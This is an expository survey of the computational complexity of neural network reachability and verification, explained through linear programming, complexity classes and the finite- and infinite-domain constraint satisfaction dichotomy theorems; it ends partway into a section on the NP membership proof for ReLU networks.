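# The computational complexity of verifying neural networks through constraint satisfaction

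## Neural networks, reachability questions and complexity classes

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple parts, with numerical settings that training fits to data. Neural network verification tries to prove that a network has a stated property on every input in a given range, for instance that no small change to a photograph of a stop sign alters the network's classification. Demand for verification comes mainly from safety-critical uses. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) cites autonomous cars and medical diagnostics, and describes networks as opaque models in which small changes can have significant effects.

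Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the length of its input. For neural network verification, this growth depends heavily on the network's activation function. Researchers can make that dependence precise by rewriting verification as a constraint satisfaction problem, where the task is to find values for variables that satisfy a list of constraints of a few fixed kinds.

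### Networks, specifications and reachability

A feedforward network is a sequence of layers. The input layer holds n real numbers x₁, …, xₙ. Each node in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a function of one variable, the activation function, to the sum. Each later layer does the same with the results of the layer before it, up to the output layer. In matrix form, a layer maps a vector x to f(Ax + b), where the matrix A holds the weights, the vector b holds the biases and f acts on each coordinate separately. The weights and biases are rational numbers, so a network has an exact finite description. The inputs can be any real numbers, and the arithmetic is exact.

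The most common activation function in this field is ReLU(x) = max(0, x). A ReLU node is active when its weighted sum is at least 0, and then it passes the sum on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. ReLU is piecewise linear: its graph consists of finitely many straight pieces, here two. Sigmoid and tanh have curved graphs. Output nodes often use the identity function, which leaves the sum as it is. With the identity everywhere, the whole stack would collapse into a single linear map, so a network owes everything beyond linear behaviour to its activation functions. Bollig gives a small network of three ReLU nodes that computes a maximum:

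max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

For the inputs 3 and 5 the three terms are 0, 5 and 0.

In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) state the reachability problem for a network N, an input specification and an output specification. The problem is to decide whether some real vector x satisfies the input specification while N(x) satisfies the output specification. Each specification is a finite list of linear inequalities with rational coefficients, such as 2y₁ − y₂ ≤ 3, joined only by "and". An equation counts as two inequalities. The name comes from software verification, where one checks whether a program can get from certain starting states to certain final ones. Sälzer and Lange note that the issue in an ordinary program is the length of the run, whereas the number of layers fixes the length of a network's computation, and an output may be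 unreachable because of the continuum of possible inputs.

### A small instance, solved by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU nodes and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ + h₂

Let the input specification be 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, and let the output specification be y ≥ 3/2. Each of the two ReLU nodes is either active or inactive, which gives four cases, and in each case y is a linear function of the inputs.

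| h₁ | h₂ | Inputs in this case | y | What y ≥ 3/2 would require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x₁ ≥ x₂, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 2x₁ − 1 | x₁ ≥ 5/4 |
| active | inactive | x₁ ≥ x₂, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ ≥ x₂ + 3/2 |
| inactive | active | x₁ ≤ x₂, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 5/2 |
| inactive | inactive | x₁ ≤ x₂, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 ≥ 3/2 |

(The cases overlap where a weighted sum is exactly 0, but this is harmless because both pieces of ReLU give 0 there.) No point of the square meets any of the four requirements, so the answer is no. If the output specification were y ≥ 3/4, the first row would require only x₁ ≥ 7/8, and the point (1, 1/2) would meet the specification, since both nodes output 1/2 there and y is 1.

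### Robustness as a reachability question

An image classifier takes the brightness of each pixel as input and produces one score per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Suppose it classifies an image p = (p₁, …, pₙ) correctly as class c. The classifier is robust at p, for a margin ε, if it keeps that answer whenever each pixel changes by at most ε. The images within the margin satisfy

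pᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ pᵢ + ε for every pixel i,

and these inequalities describe a box around p. They form the input specification. For a wrong class j, the output specification is the single inequality yⱼ ≥ y_c, which counts a tie as a failure. A yes to this reachability question means that an image in the box exists on which class j draws level or wins.

For handwritten digits in 28 by 28 pixel images, the box takes 1,568 inequalities and there are nine wrong classes. Since a specification cannot contain "or", this makes nine reachability questions. Alternatively, one can append copies of Bollig's maximum network to compute the highest wrong score m, and ask only whether m ≥ y_c is reachable. The small instance above is a robustness question of this kind if we treat (1/2, 1/2) as a two-pixel image, set ε = 1/2 and let y be the score of the only wrong class. If the right class has a constant score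 of 3/2, the table proves that the classifier is robust at that image. With a constant score of 3/4 it is not robust, and (1, 1/2) is a counterexample.

Bollig lists other desirable properties of networks. Fairness, in one version, means that two loan applicants who differ only in features such as gender get the same decision. Equivalence means that a small network gives the same classifications as the large one it is to replace. Both properties compare two computations, so one can place the two networks side by side in a larger one and search for inputs on which the results differ. Some properties cannot be expressed as a search of this kind because they mix "for all" with "there exists", for example the property that every possible output has an input leading to it.

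### Deciding and sampling

One could also run the network on many inputs from the box and check for errors. If any output meets the output specification, the answer is yes. Even after many harmless inputs, an untested one could still cause an error, so Sälzer and Lange class testing and adversarial attacks (searches for inputs that fool a network) among the methods that cannot guarantee the absence of errors.

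The small network shows how random testing can miss a solution. With the output specification y ≥ 1 the answer is yes, and the points that satisfy it are exactly those on the edge x₁ = 1. The edge has area zero, so random points from the square miss it with probability 1. With y ≥ 0.99 about 0.5 per cent of the square qualifies, and a hundred random points still all miss it about 60 per cent of the time. With more inputs, the fraction can be far smaller. If failure requires each of 100 inputs to lie in the upper half of its range, the failures fill a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the box. The case table covers every point of the square in four steps. The work an exact method must do depends on the number of such cases, and complexity theory provides ways to measure that work.

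### Decision problems, size and reductions

A decision problem is a set of instances, each with a yes or no answer. Reachability is a decision problem whose instances each consist of a network and two specifications. The size of an instance is the number of bits needed to write it down. A rational number is written as a numerator and a denominator in binary, so the weight 3/1000 takes 2 + 10 bits and the weight 1,000,000 takes 20. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is bounded by a fixed polynomial in the size of the instance. An algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the value of a weight does not run in polynomial time, because the value can be exponential in the number of bits.

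A polynomial-time reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time algorithm that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A polynomial-time algorithm for B therefore gives one for A. For example, using the maximum network to turn "is there a misclassified image in this box?" into a reachability question is a reduction. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to the class, so complete problems are in this sense the hardest in their class.

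### The complexity classes

In the table below, "short" means of a length polynomial in the size of the instance.

| Class | Which problems belong to it | An example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Those that some algorithm solves in polynomial time | Does a system of linear inequalities have a real solution? |
| NP | Those in which every yes-instance, and no other, has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | 3SAT: can true/false values satisfy a list of conditions, each of the form "a or b or c"? |
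| coNP | Those that become NP problems when yes and no change places | Is a logical formula true whatever values its variables take? |
| Polynomial hierarchy (PH) | Those that a fixed number of alternations of "there exists" and "for all" over short bit strings can express, followed by a polynomial-time check | Is there a choice of x for which a formula holds whatever y is? |
| ∃R | Those that reduce in polynomial time to asking whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution | Do several polynomials with integer coefficients have a common real zero? |
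| PSPACE | Those that some algorithm solves with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs | Is a logical formula with any number of alternating quantifiers true? |
| NEXP | Like NP, except that the certificate and the checking time may be exponentially long | 3SAT, when a small circuit describes an exponentially long list of conditions |
| Undecidable problems | Those for which no algorithm answers every instance correctly, whatever time it has | Does a given program ever halt? |

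Sälzer and Lange prove that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete. A yes answer means that a bad input exists, so the opposite question of whether the network is safe is coNP-complete.

The class ∃R (read "exists R"), the least familiar of these, arises when networks have curved activation functions. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, define it through sentences of the form "there exist real numbers x₁, …, xₙ such that …", followed by polynomial equations and inequalities joined with "and", "or" and "not". Every NP problem can be written in this form, since a logical condition such as "p or not q or r" becomes "p = 1 or q = 0 or r = 1". John Canny proved in the 1980s that polynomial memory is enough to decide whether such a sentence is true.

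Using the solution itself as the certificate does not prove that ∃R equals NP, because the solution can be too long to write out. The equation x² = 2, for example, has only irrational solutions, whose digits never end. Schaefer and colleagues also give the equations x₀ = 2, x₁ = x₀², x₂ = x₁² and so on up to xₙ. These equations take little space, but their solution has xₙ = 2^(2ⁿ), a number with more than 2ⁿ binary digits, which is over a quadrillion for n = 50.

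The known inclusions form two chains:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ ∃R ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ NEXP

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PH ⊆ PSPACE

The class coNP also lies between P and PH. Schaefer and colleagues call the relation between ∃R and the polynomial hierarchy wide open. In 2024 they could not rule out that NP = ∃R, though they report that most consider it unlikely. Nondeterministic time hierarchy theorems from the 1970s prove that NP is smaller than NEXP, so at least one inclusion between NP and NEXP must be strict, but the theorems don't show which. A NEXP-complete problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, while for an NP-complete or ∃R-complete problem this follows only if we assume that P ≠ NP.

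That assumption is still a conjecture as of December 2026, as are NP ≠ coNP, which would imply it, and the belief that the levels of the polynomial hierarchy are all different. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that only add and multiply. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the original question remains open because such circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computation, and the proof provides no technique for handling ordinary computation. He considers P versus NP far out of reach. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, looked at the same week's results and felt that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". The two views do not quite contradict each other, since Fortnow bases his on the lack of a technique and Aaronson bases his on the pace of discovery.

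Researchers commonly assumed that 3SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables, a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time is asymptotically subexponential. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, computed that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits into a computer. NP-completeness results still stand, but lower bounds on running time that assume the hypothesis have lost their support.

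### Why linear programming is in P

The decision version of linear programming is the problem of deciding whether a system of linear inequalities with rational coefficients has a real solution. This problem is in P. Every row of the case table above is such a system, and the polynomial-time results about verification all rely on solving such systems quickly.

The first is that solutions need not be long. If the solution set of a system in n variables has a corner, then the corner is the only point at which some n of the inequalities hold as equations. If there is no corner, writing each variable as the difference of two non-negative ones creates one. Cramer's rule gives the corner's coordinates as ratios of determinants, and a determinant's bit length is at most polynomial in that of its matrix. Repeated squaring, which made the numbers so large in ∃R, cannot occur here because variables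 are never multiplied together.

The existence of a short solution by itself only places the problem in NP. The second fact is that a solution can be found quickly, which Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 with the ellipsoid method. The method first loosens all the inequalities by an amount too small to make an unsolvable system solvable, but large enough to give the solution set of a solvable system a certain minimum volume. It then takes a ball large enough to contain a short solution, if there is one, and tests its centre. If the centre violates an inequality, all solutions in the ball lie in one half of it, and the method encloses that half in an ellipsoid whose volume is smaller by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(n+1))). It repeats this with each new ellipsoid until a centre satisfies every inequality or the volume falls below the minimum, in which case the system has no solution. The number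 of steps is polynomial because the logarithms of the first and last volumes are polynomial in the input size.

Strict inequalities add little computation. One replaces each a·x < b with a·x + t ≤ b, using the same t ≤ 1 in every strict inequality, and maximizes t. The strict system has a solution exactly when the maximum t is positive. It is essential that the variables can take any real value, because the problem becomes NP-complete if they must be 0 or 1.

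In Khachiyan's method, the number of arithmetic operations grows with the bit length of the coefficients. It was a famous open question whether a polynomial bound could depend only on the number of variables and inequalities. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI answered it in November 2026 with a strongly polynomial algorithm, which has such a bound. News from the same week concerns the older simplex method, which walks from corner to corner along the edges of the solution set. According to Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, the conjecture that a polynomially short walk always connects two corners is false. No rule for choosing edges can therefore make the simplex method polynomial from every starting corner. Linear programming is in P regardless of these results.

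For a network with k ReLU nodes, the case table has up to 2ᵏ rows, and each row is an easy linear program. Sälzer and Lange observe that reachability is therefore solvable in polynomial time when k is bounded by a constant. With 50 nodes, the table can have more than 10¹⁵ rows.

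## Constraint satisfaction problems and their dichotomy theorems

Each row of the case table for a ReLU network is a list of linear inequalities that must all hold. Constraint satisfaction problems (CSPs) generalize this form, which also appears in many problems outside geometry. In a CSP, the task is to decide whether some assignment of values to the variables satisfies every condition in a list. CSP theory matters for verification because some of its theorems settle the complexity of a whole family of problems at once, including problems that nobody has studied individually.

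### Domain, constraint language and instance

The domain D of a CSP is the set of values that a variable can take. A relation on D is a set of tuples of these values, all of the same length, that lists the combinations it allows. For example, the relation ≤ on the real numbers is the set of all pairs (a, b) with a ≤ b. A constraint language Γ is a finite list of relations on D. An instance of CSP(Γ) consists of finitely many variables and constraints, and each constraint applies one relation from Γ to some of the variables. A variable may occur in many constraints, or several times in one. A solution gives every variable a value from D so that every constraint holds, and the problem is to decide whether a solution exists.

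Three familiar problems fit this definition.

| Problem | Domain | Constraint language | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SAT | {0, 1} | For each of the eight triples of 0s and 1s, the relation that allows all the other triples | One constraint per clause; "a or b or not c" excludes only (0, 0, 1) |
| 3-colouring of a graph | Three colours | ≠ | One variable per vertex, one constraint per edge |
| Linear equations modulo 2 | {0, 1} | x + y + z = 0 and x + y + z = 1 (modulo 2) | One constraint per equation |

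The third language can express a longer equation such as a + b + c + d = 1 by using an extra variable u and the two equations a + b + u = 0 and u + c + d = 1. The first two problems are NP-complete, while the third is in P because Gaussian elimination works modulo 2 as it does over the reals.

The constraint language Γ is fixed as part of the problem's definition, and only the instance varies. Each Γ therefore has its own complexity, which one can try to determine from its relations. If the language were part of the input, there would be a single problem, which would be NP-hard because it includes 3-colouring. Bodirsky, Jonsson and von Oertzen (2012) note in *Essential Convexity and Complexity of Semi-Algebraic Constraints* that how an instance represents the relations does not matter when the language is finite.

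### Primitive positive definitions

A language can express relations it does not contain. A primitive positive definition of a relation R from Γ is a formula that begins "there exist values u₁, …, uₘ such that" and continues with constraints from Γ and equations between variables, joined by "and". It cannot contain "or", "not" or "for all".

Bodirsky (2026), in *Graph Homomorphisms and Universal Algebra*, gives an example with five values arranged in a circle. The only relation is N(x, y), which holds when x and y are neighbours. The formula

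there exist p and q such that N(x, p) and N(p, q) and N(q, y)

describes a walk of three steps from x to y. Three steps of +1 or −1 add up to ±1 or ±3, so the walk can end at any of the five values except its start. The formula therefore defines the relation x ≠ y.

Jeavons, Cohen and Gyssens proved that adding such a relation R to Γ leaves the complexity of the CSP unchanged. One direction is immediate, since every instance over Γ is also an instance over the larger language. For the other direction, we replace each constraint R(x₁, …, xₖ) in an instance with the constraints in R's definition, using fresh variables for u₁, …, uₘ each time, and merge any two variables that the definition equates. A solution of the old instance extends to the new one, because suitable values for the fresh variables exist. Conversely, a solution of the new instance satisfies every copy of the definition, so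 its values on the old variables satisfy each constraint R(x₁, …, xₖ). The definition has a fixed length, so the new instance is larger by at most a constant factor.

In the example, the larger language contains ≠ on five values, so its CSP includes the 5-colouring problem, which is NP-complete. By the lemma, the CSP whose only relation is N is NP-complete too. Most hardness proofs for CSPs likewise find a primitive positive definition of a relation already known to be hard.

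### Linear programming as a CSP

Bodirsky, Jonsson and von Oertzen show that linear programming can be written as a CSP with a finite language, even though infinitely many coefficients are possible. Three relations on the real numbers are enough: x ≤ y, x + y = z, and {1}, which only the number 1 satisfies.

To write y = 13x, one could add x to itself twelve times. Doubling is quicker:

x + x = a (so a = 2x)

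a + a = b (so b = 4x)

b + b = c (so c = 8x)

b + c = d (so d = 12x)

d + x = y (so y = 13x)

The binary form of 13 is 1101, so 13x = 8x + 4x + x. Three doublings produce 2x, 4x and 8x, and two additions sum the terms needed. A coefficient with k bits needs at most k − 1 doublings and k − 1 additions. For y = 1,000,000x that comes to 25 constraints, where repeated addition would take 999,999. The lemma of Jeavons and his co-authors concerns a relation whose definition has a fixed length, but the coefficients of a linear program are part of the input, so this saving is essential to keep the length of each definition polynomial in the number of bits.

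To complete the translation, one multiplies each inequality by a common denominator to remove fractions and moves negative terms to the other side to remove minus signs. For example, 3x − 13y ≤ 2 becomes 3x ≤ 13y + 2. The constant 2 is the sum of two copies of a variable constrained to equal 1, and the constraint z + z = z forces z to be 0. Linear programming and the CSP of these three relations therefore reduce to each other in polynomial time, so the CSP is in P because linear programming is. This CSP is a natural starting point for a classification over the reals, which adds further relations to these three and determines when the problem becomes hard.

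### Schaefer's theorem for two values

In 1978, Thomas Schaefer (not Marcus Schaefer, the first author of the work on ∃R) classified all CSPs with the domain {0, 1}. CSP(Γ) is in P if all the relations in Γ fit the same row of the table below, and otherwise it is NP-complete.

| What holds for every relation in Γ | How to solve an instance |
|---|---|
| It allows the tuple (0, …, 0) | Set every variable to 0 |
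| It allows the tuple (1, …, 1) | Set every variable to 1 |
| Horn clauses define it, which contain at most one variable without "not" | Start with all 0s and change to 1 only what the clauses force |
| Clauses with at most one negated variable define it | The same with 0 and 1 exchanged |
| Clauses with at most two variables define it | Follow chains of implications (2SAT) |
| Linear equations modulo 2 define it | Gaussian elimination |

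The single-row requirement matters because two easy languages can be hard when combined. For example, the equation x + y + z = 0 modulo 2 fits the last row, the Horn clause "x and y imply z" fits the third, and the relation {1} fits both. No row covers all three relations, so the CSP of the combined language is NP-complete.

Schaefer's theorem is a dichotomy theorem because it shows that every CSP over two values is either in P or NP-complete. Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that if P ≠ NP, then NP contains problems that are neither in P nor NP-complete. By Schaefer's theorem, none of these intermediate problems is a CSP over two values.

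### Polymorphisms

Each of the six easy cases has a rule for combining solutions into further solutions. Let f be an operation that takes k values from D and returns one value in D. The operation f preserves a relation R if applying it coordinate by coordinate to any k tuples in R gives a tuple in R. If f preserves every relation in Γ, it is a polymorphism of Γ. Given k solutions of an instance, applying a polymorphism f to the k values of each variable gives a solution, because f preserves the relation in every constraint.

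For Horn clauses the operation is the minimum of two values. If two assignments satisfy the clause "a and b imply c", so does the assignment that takes the smaller value of each variable. If a and b are both 1 in this new assignment, they are 1 in both original assignments, so c is 1 in both and therefore in the new one. The clause "a or b", which is not Horn, allows (1, 0) and (0, 1), but their minimum is (0, 0), which violates it.

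The algorithm in the table works because of this property. Since the minimum of any two solutions is a solution, a solvable instance has a smallest solution, in which a variable is 1 only if it is 1 in every solution. The algorithm starts with all variables at 0. Whenever an implication has true premises and a false conclusion, the algorithm changes the conclusion to 1. Every solution must do the same, so the algorithm only sets a variable to 1 if it is 1 in every solution. All the implications hold after at most as many changes as there are variables. The algorithm then checks the remaining clauses, which have the form "not a or not b". If they all hold, it has found the smallest solution. If one fails, its variables would have to be 1 in any solution, which would violate the clause, so the instance has no solution.

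The majority operation, which returns the value that occurs at least twice among three, preserves clauses of two variables. Given three solutions to the clause "a or b", at least one of the two variables is 1 in two or more of them, so its majority value is 1 and the clause remains true. The operation x + y + z preserves linear equations modulo 2, since adding three copies of an equation modulo 2 gives the same equation, so the sum of three solutions is also a solution. In the first two rows of the table, the operation is the constant 0 or the constant 1.

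Over a finite domain, the polymorphisms of a language determine its complexity. This follows from a theorem from the 1960s that a relation R has a primitive positive definition from Γ exactly when every polymorphism of Γ preserves R. Bodirsky gives a proof. If R has such a definition, every polymorphism of Γ preserves R, because it can be applied to the values of the auxiliary variables as well as the others. For the converse, suppose that R consists of the w tuples t₁, …, t_w.

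- Introduce one variable for every w-tuple of domain values, which makes |D|ʷ variables.
- Apply a relation from Γ to some of these variables whenever it holds in each of the w coordinates.
- A solution of this instance assigns a value to every w-tuple. It is therefore an operation with w arguments, and the constraints ensure that it is a polymorphism.
- The first entries of t₁, …, t_w form a w-tuple and so name one of the variables. The second entries name another, and so on. Across all solutions, the values of these variables are exactly the tuples f(t₁, …, t_w) for the polymorphisms f.

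These tuples include t₁, …, t_w, because an operation that returns its i-th argument is always a polymorphism. If every polymorphism preserves R, then t₁, …, t_w are the only such tuples. Existentially quantifying the other variables then gives the definition of R.

Together with the lemma on primitive positive definitions, the theorem implies that two finite languages on the same finite domain have equally hard CSPs if they have the same polymorphisms. A language with more polymorphisms can define fewer relations, so its CSP is no harder. The language of 3-colouring, whose only relation is ≠ on three colours, has few polymorphisms. Bodirsky proves that each of them returns one of its arguments, possibly with the colours renamed, so it does not combine solutions. Every relation that is preserved by all renamings of the colours is therefore definable from ≠.

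The theorem also shortens the proof of Schaefer's result. When no constant operation is a polymorphism of Γ, the proof depends on whether Γ can define the relation NAE, which allows every triple of 0s and 1s except (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). If NAE is definable from Γ, then CSP(Γ) is NP-complete. If not, some polymorphism of Γ violates NAE. Emil Post's older classification of the operations on two values shows that repeatedly composing this polymorphism yields the minimum, the maximum, the majority or x + y + z, each of which gives a polynomial-time algorithm for CSP(Γ).

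### The dichotomy for all finite domains

Tomás Feder and Moshe Vardi conjectured in 1993 that every CSP with a finite domain is in P or NP-complete. Jeavons later showed that a language's polymorphisms determine the complexity of its CSP. Bulatov, Jeavons and Krokhin then proved that certain languages with poor polymorphisms have NP-complete CSPs, and conjectured that all the others are in P (Marković, Maróti and colleagues, *SMB algebras II*, 2026). Researchers settled many special cases before the general proof, including undirected graphs and languages that contain every one-place relation (Dmitriy Zhuk, *A Proof of the CSP Dichotomy Conjecture*, 2017). Zhuk, in the same paper, and Bulatov, in *A dichotomy theorem for nonuniform CSPs* (2017), independently proved the full conjecture.

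The exact criterion uses an operation that treats a single dissenting argument in the same way wherever it stands. A weak near-unanimity operation satisfies

f(y, x, …, x) = f(x, y, x, …, x) = … = f(x, …, x, y)

for all x and y in the domain. CSP(Γ) is in P if Γ has such a polymorphism with at least two arguments, and it is NP-complete if it does not. The minimum qualifies because min(x, y) = min(y, x). The majority returns x in every position and x + y + z returns y in every position, so they qualify as well. An operation that picks its first argument does not, since moving y changes the result, and this puts 3-colouring on the hard side.

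The NP-hardness was known before 2017, and the difficult part was finding a polynomial-time algorithm for all the remaining languages. *A simplified proof of the CSP Dichotomy Conjecture and XY-symmetric operations* (Zhuk, 2024) outlines Zhuk's algorithm. It keeps a list of possible values for each variable and deletes values that cannot fit the constraints. Then it looks for a variable whose list has a "strong" subset. If the instance has any solution, it also has one in which this variable takes a value from the subset, so the algorithm can discard the other values. For Horn clauses, {0} is a strong subset of {0, 1}, because a minimum is 0 whenever one of its arguments is 0.

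When no list has a strong subset, each list with at least two values splits into blocks that behave like numbers modulo primes. The instance then resembles a system of unknown linear equations. To test whether a choice of blocks contains a solution, the algorithm restricts each variable to its block and recursively solves the resulting CSP, which has smaller domains. From such tests it works out a new equation, restricts the search to the choices that satisfy it, and repeats. Each round lowers the dimension of the remaining space, so the process ends with either a solution or a proof that none exists. The algorithm thus combines propagation and Gaussian elimination, the two methods used when variables have only two values.

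Both algorithms depend on the language being fixed. Zhuk notes that they work only when the domain and its algebraic properties are known in advance, and that no known algorithm solves all the tractable cases uniformly. *Singleton algorithms for the Constraint Satisfaction Problem* (2025) examines one family of candidates for such an algorithm. A singleton algorithm fixes one constraint to one of its allowed tuples, runs a simpler algorithm on the result, and deletes the tuple if the simpler algorithm returns "no". It repeats this until it can delete no more tuples.

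### Simpler proofs and computer-checked proofs

The original proofs were very hard to follow. In Zhuk's first proof, the linear structure existed only on the small sets of values left after many reductions, and he needed a complicated induction to get from these back to the whole domain. The 2024 version replaces this with equivalence relations on the original domain, so each reduction either goes to a strong subset or comes from a property of the whole domain.

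In 2026, Marković and colleagues still called both proofs very complicated. They study languages whose polymorphisms mix the behaviour of the minimum with that of linear equations. Each behaviour alone has a well-understood algorithm, so the difficulty comes from the mixture. Bulatov gave a proof that these languages are tractable shortly before his general theorem. Marković and colleagues found a gap in that earlier proof and closed it in two ways, one of which does not rely on the general theorem. They also show that the two general proofs are more alike on these languages than people had thought.

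This work may lead to a short proof of the dichotomy theorem, but none exists yet. *A 10-page proof of the Dichotomy Theorem (using the Dichotomy Theorem)*, a February 2026 talk by Marković (2026), presented a compact algorithm that repeatedly shrinks the lists of values until a known method applies. The argument is circular because it needs Zhuk's theorem on strong subsets for an auxiliary instance larger than the original, and the only known proof of that step assumes the dichotomy.

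There seems to be no computer-checked proof of the Bulatov–Zhuk theorem as of December 2026. The closest work on the theorem itself is *Proof complexity of universal algebra in a CSP dichotomy proof*, which shows on paper that a weak system of arithmetic can prove that Zhuk's algorithm never rejects a solvable instance. It follows that unsolvable instances have short proofs of unsolvability in a certain logical calculus. A computer-checked dichotomy does exist for a neighbouring family of Holant problems, which ask for a weighted count of assignments in which each variable belongs to two constraints. *A Dichotomy for Complex Boolean Holant with Binary Disequality* (2026) comes with proofs in the language Lean. Another Lean project, *General-Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, aims in the long term to formalise the dichotomy for CSPs in which constraints carry costs, and has partial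 results so far.

### Why no dichotomy covers all infinite domains

Jonsson and Thapper (2015) recall in *Constraint Satisfaction and Semilinear Expansions of Addition* that every computational problem is polynomial-time equivalent to some CSP with an infinite domain, and conclude that a full classification of such CSPs is impossible.

The doubling trick gives an easy proof of half of this, even on the real line. For any decision problem, we can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let S be the set of numbers whose answer is yes. Let the constraint language consist of x + y = z, {1} and the one-place relation S. To test whether 13 is in S, we write constraints that force a variable v to equal 13, and add the constraint that v is in S. This instance has a solution exactly when 13 is in S. The instance for a number n needs only about as many constraints as n has bits, so the CSP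 is at least as hard as the original problem. If S is the set of numbers of programs that eventually halt, the CSP is undecidable. Equivalence also requires the CSP to be no harder than the original problem, which takes a more careful choice of relations.

If P ≠ NP, the dichotomy fails for infinite domains in general, because some infinite-domain CSPs are equivalent to Ladner's intermediate problems. Undecidable CSPs also arise without an artificial set S. Over the integers, the relations x + y = z, x · y = z and {1} can express whether a polynomial equation has an integer solution, which Yuri Matiyasevich proved undecidable in 1970. Over the reals, the same three relations give a problem in ∃R.

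The algebraic method is also weaker over infinite domains. Polymorphisms still preserve every relation that a language can define, but a relation that all the polymorphisms preserve may not be definable. The proof above introduced a variable for every w-tuple of values, so an infinite domain would make the instance infinite. Any classification over the reals must therefore restrict the relations that a language may contain.

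### The programme for infinite domains in 2026

The most studied restriction allows an infinite domain but requires a large amount of symmetry. A structure is a domain together with its relations, and a symmetry is a permutation of the domain that preserves all the relations. A countable structure is ω-categorical if, for each n, its n-tuples fall into finitely many classes, where two tuples are in the same class if a symmetry takes one to the other. The rational numbers with the relation < are an example, because any increasing list of n rationals can be taken to any other by a symmetry. The class of a tuple therefore depends only on the order of its entries and which of them are equal.

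This condition alone is too weak for a dichotomy. *A Non-Dichotomy for CSPs of Stable ω-Categorical Structures* (Bodirsky, Bradley-Williams et al., 2026) reports that earlier work had found ω-categorical structures with undecidable CSPs, others with CSPs complete for each level of the polynomial hierarchy, and, if P ≠ NP, one whose CSP is in coNP but is neither in P nor coNP-complete. It is still open whether the CSP of an ω-categorical structure can be intermediate within NP.

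Bodirsky and colleagues show that stable ω-categorical structures can have undecidable CSPs. Stability is a condition from logic that forbids infinite order patterns in a structure. Such patterns are a natural way to encode computations, so one could have hoped that forbidding them would make the CSPs decidable. The counterexamples are infinite graphs. For some of these graphs, the CSP with the edge relation alone is NP-complete, but it becomes undecidable when one adds the relation "different and not joined by an edge". The lemma of Jeavons and colleagues does not apply to this relation because its definition uses "not", and the lemma covers only definitions with "there exists" and "and".

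Manuel Bodirsky and Michael Pinsker proposed a narrower class of languages and conjectured a dichotomy between P and NP-complete for it. Each language in the class consists of finitely many relations definable by logical formulas in a finitely bounded homogeneous structure. A structure is homogeneous if every match between two finite parts extends to a symmetry of the whole, and finitely bounded if a finite list of forbidden patterns describes which finite parts occur. The rationals with < meet both conditions, and the dichotomy holds for all languages definable from them. For example, the CSP of < is in P, since it only requires checking for cycles, while the CSP of the relation "y lies between x and z" is NP-complete.

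The general conjecture is still open. *Constraint Satisfaction Problems over Finitely Bounded Homogeneous Structures* (2026) proves a coarser division for the class, between CSPs that a single first-order formula can decide and those that are at least as hard as every problem solvable in logarithmic memory. The proof started as a new proof for finite domains and was then extended to this class, which suggests that a suitable new proof of the Bulatov–Zhuk theorem might also extend to it.

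Over finite domains, the equations that a language's polymorphisms satisfy determine whether the language can express all finite CSPs. Over infinite domains, the corresponding test had an extra condition on limits of polymorphisms. In November 2026, Karl and Pinsker proved in *Automatic Continuity for projective clone homomorphisms* that this condition always holds for a large class of languages, including those in the known classifications. This makes one criterion for hardness purely algebraic. The result does not provide an algorithm for the languages conjectured to be easy, and finding an algorithm was the difficult part over finite domains too.

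Even a proof of the conjecture would not cover linear programming, because the underlying structure is not ω-categorical. An automorphism of the reals that preserves x + y = z and {1} fixes every rational number, and if it also preserves ≤, it fixes every real number, so there are infinitely many orbits. Classifications that start from linear programming use geometry instead. The midpoint (x + y)/2 is a polymorphism of ≤, x + y = z and {1}, so every relation that these three define is convex, and the complexity of a larger language depends on how far its relations depart from convexity. Jonsson and Thapper obtain a dichotomy for all finite languages of semilinear relations that include x + y = z.

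## Rewriting network reachability as a constraint satisfaction problem

For a ReLU network, the weighted sums are linear equations and the specifications are linear inequalities, so reachability differs from a linear program only in the equation h = ReLU(s) at each node. This suggests treating reachability as the CSP of ≤, x + y = z and {1} with one more relation in its language. A theorem from 2023 makes this idea exact for every activation function. The first proofs that reachability is NP-complete for ReLU networks used a more direct reduction from 3SAT, and two mistakes in that approach show which steps need care.

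### Why the certificate is not the input

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues, 2017) presents a verifier for ReLU networks and argues that the problem it solves is NP-complete. The argument for membership in NP is to guess an input x as the certificate, compute N(x) and check both specifications. Sälzer and Lange objected that a certificate must be short, and that this argument does not limit the number of digits in x.

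The gap matters because the argument uses no property of ReLU, so it would apply equally to networks whose nodes square their inputs. For those networks, every solution may be irrational, as with x² = 2.

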